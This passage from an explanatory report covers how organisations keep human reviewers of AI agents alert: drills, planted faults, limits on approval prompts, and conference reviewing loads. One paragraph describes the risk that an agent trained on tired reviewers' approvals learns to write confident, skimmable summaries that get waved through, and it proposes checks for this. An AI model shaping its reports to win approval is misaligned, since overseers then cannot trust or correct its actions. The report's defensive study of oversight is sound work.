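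Outage drills test staffing and access as well as the reviewers' skill. During a drill, the software team may discover that the only person who can halt a release is on holiday, or that reviewers can't open the files they need without the checker. A drill announced weeks ahead, with every expert on hand, shows little about how staff would handle an unexpected outage on an ordinary night. Drills should last as long as the company would have to wait for help, or at least test whether staff could keep going for that long.

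A sensible mix for the software team would be a few dozen planted faults a year, some ordinary changes reviewed without AI each month, and an occasional drill. These amounts are guesses that the team can adjust once it has test results.

### Designing AI agents that people can oversee

These methods are harder to apply to an AI agent that carries out hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. Mitchell and colleagues list changes that developers could make to the agents, and others for the organisations that use them.

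Some of their proposals make people think at important moments. An agent could ask users to record their own decision before it shows a recommendation, or let them choose whether to see its answer. Before a serious step, it could ask what evidence would change the user's mind. It could also require the user to verify something specific before it continues. Another proposal is to offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

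If the agent did this at every step, people would soon click through the questions as they now click through approvals, so Mitchell and colleagues also propose limiting how often agents ask. An organisation would decide in advance what an agent may do alone, let software check anything that needs no judgement, and have the agent present related changes together. An engineer might approve one complete change to the payment system instead of 40 separate edits, and see how the edits fit together.

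Organisations could also watch for signs that reviewers have become careless, such as spending less time on each case while approving just as many, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous because a reviewer who is getting better also works faster. Planted errors give clearer evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one might need a break, a different task or retraining.

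They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers who know the company times them on each case can also leave a file open while they do something else. Employers would learn more and damage trust less if they used the results to adjust workloads before using them to judge individuals.

Companies may also train agents on the decisions of tired reviewers. If developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, an agent can learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk that developers should investigate. They propose comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions and, as their own idea, checking whether the agent's style changes as its users tire.

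Some of their simplest proposals concern the job itself. The person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit personally from approving it, and daily case targets shouldn't penalize people for stopping to investigate. They also recommend regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and sharing long or high-stakes reviews among several people.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They agree that better explanations and logs will help, but not that these will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and no interface will make up for a ten-hour shift.

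They also consider the view that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, and reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. That is a fair reason to keep oversight for now, but not to apply every measure on their list to every agent. If an agent only renames fields and tests catch any mistake, its reviewer hardly needs to record an opinion first. Users may also dislike the extra effort. Early evidence suggests that they prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance, which gives developers competing for users some reason to leave these features out.

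### What organisations have adopted so far

Reactor operators and airline pilots have the most developed rules for practising skills, and regulators were still enforcing those rules in 2026. Organisations that use generative AI have mostly taken smaller steps. Some open-source mentors test newcomers' knowledge directly by asking them to explain their code, but Xing and colleagues did not measure whether the newcomers learned more as a result.

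ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement for its 2025 meeting to address a shortage of reviewers. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the requirement did not cover area chairs, the more senior people who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number rose by only 31.9%, so each handled an average of 14.1 submissions, up from 11.6.

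The conference counted its people but did not measure how well they could find errors. Most companies do the same with their AI reviewers. In September 2026, Gan and Gan wrote that researchers had still not measured how people's unaided error detection changes over the long term, or the effect of requiring a minimum level of it.
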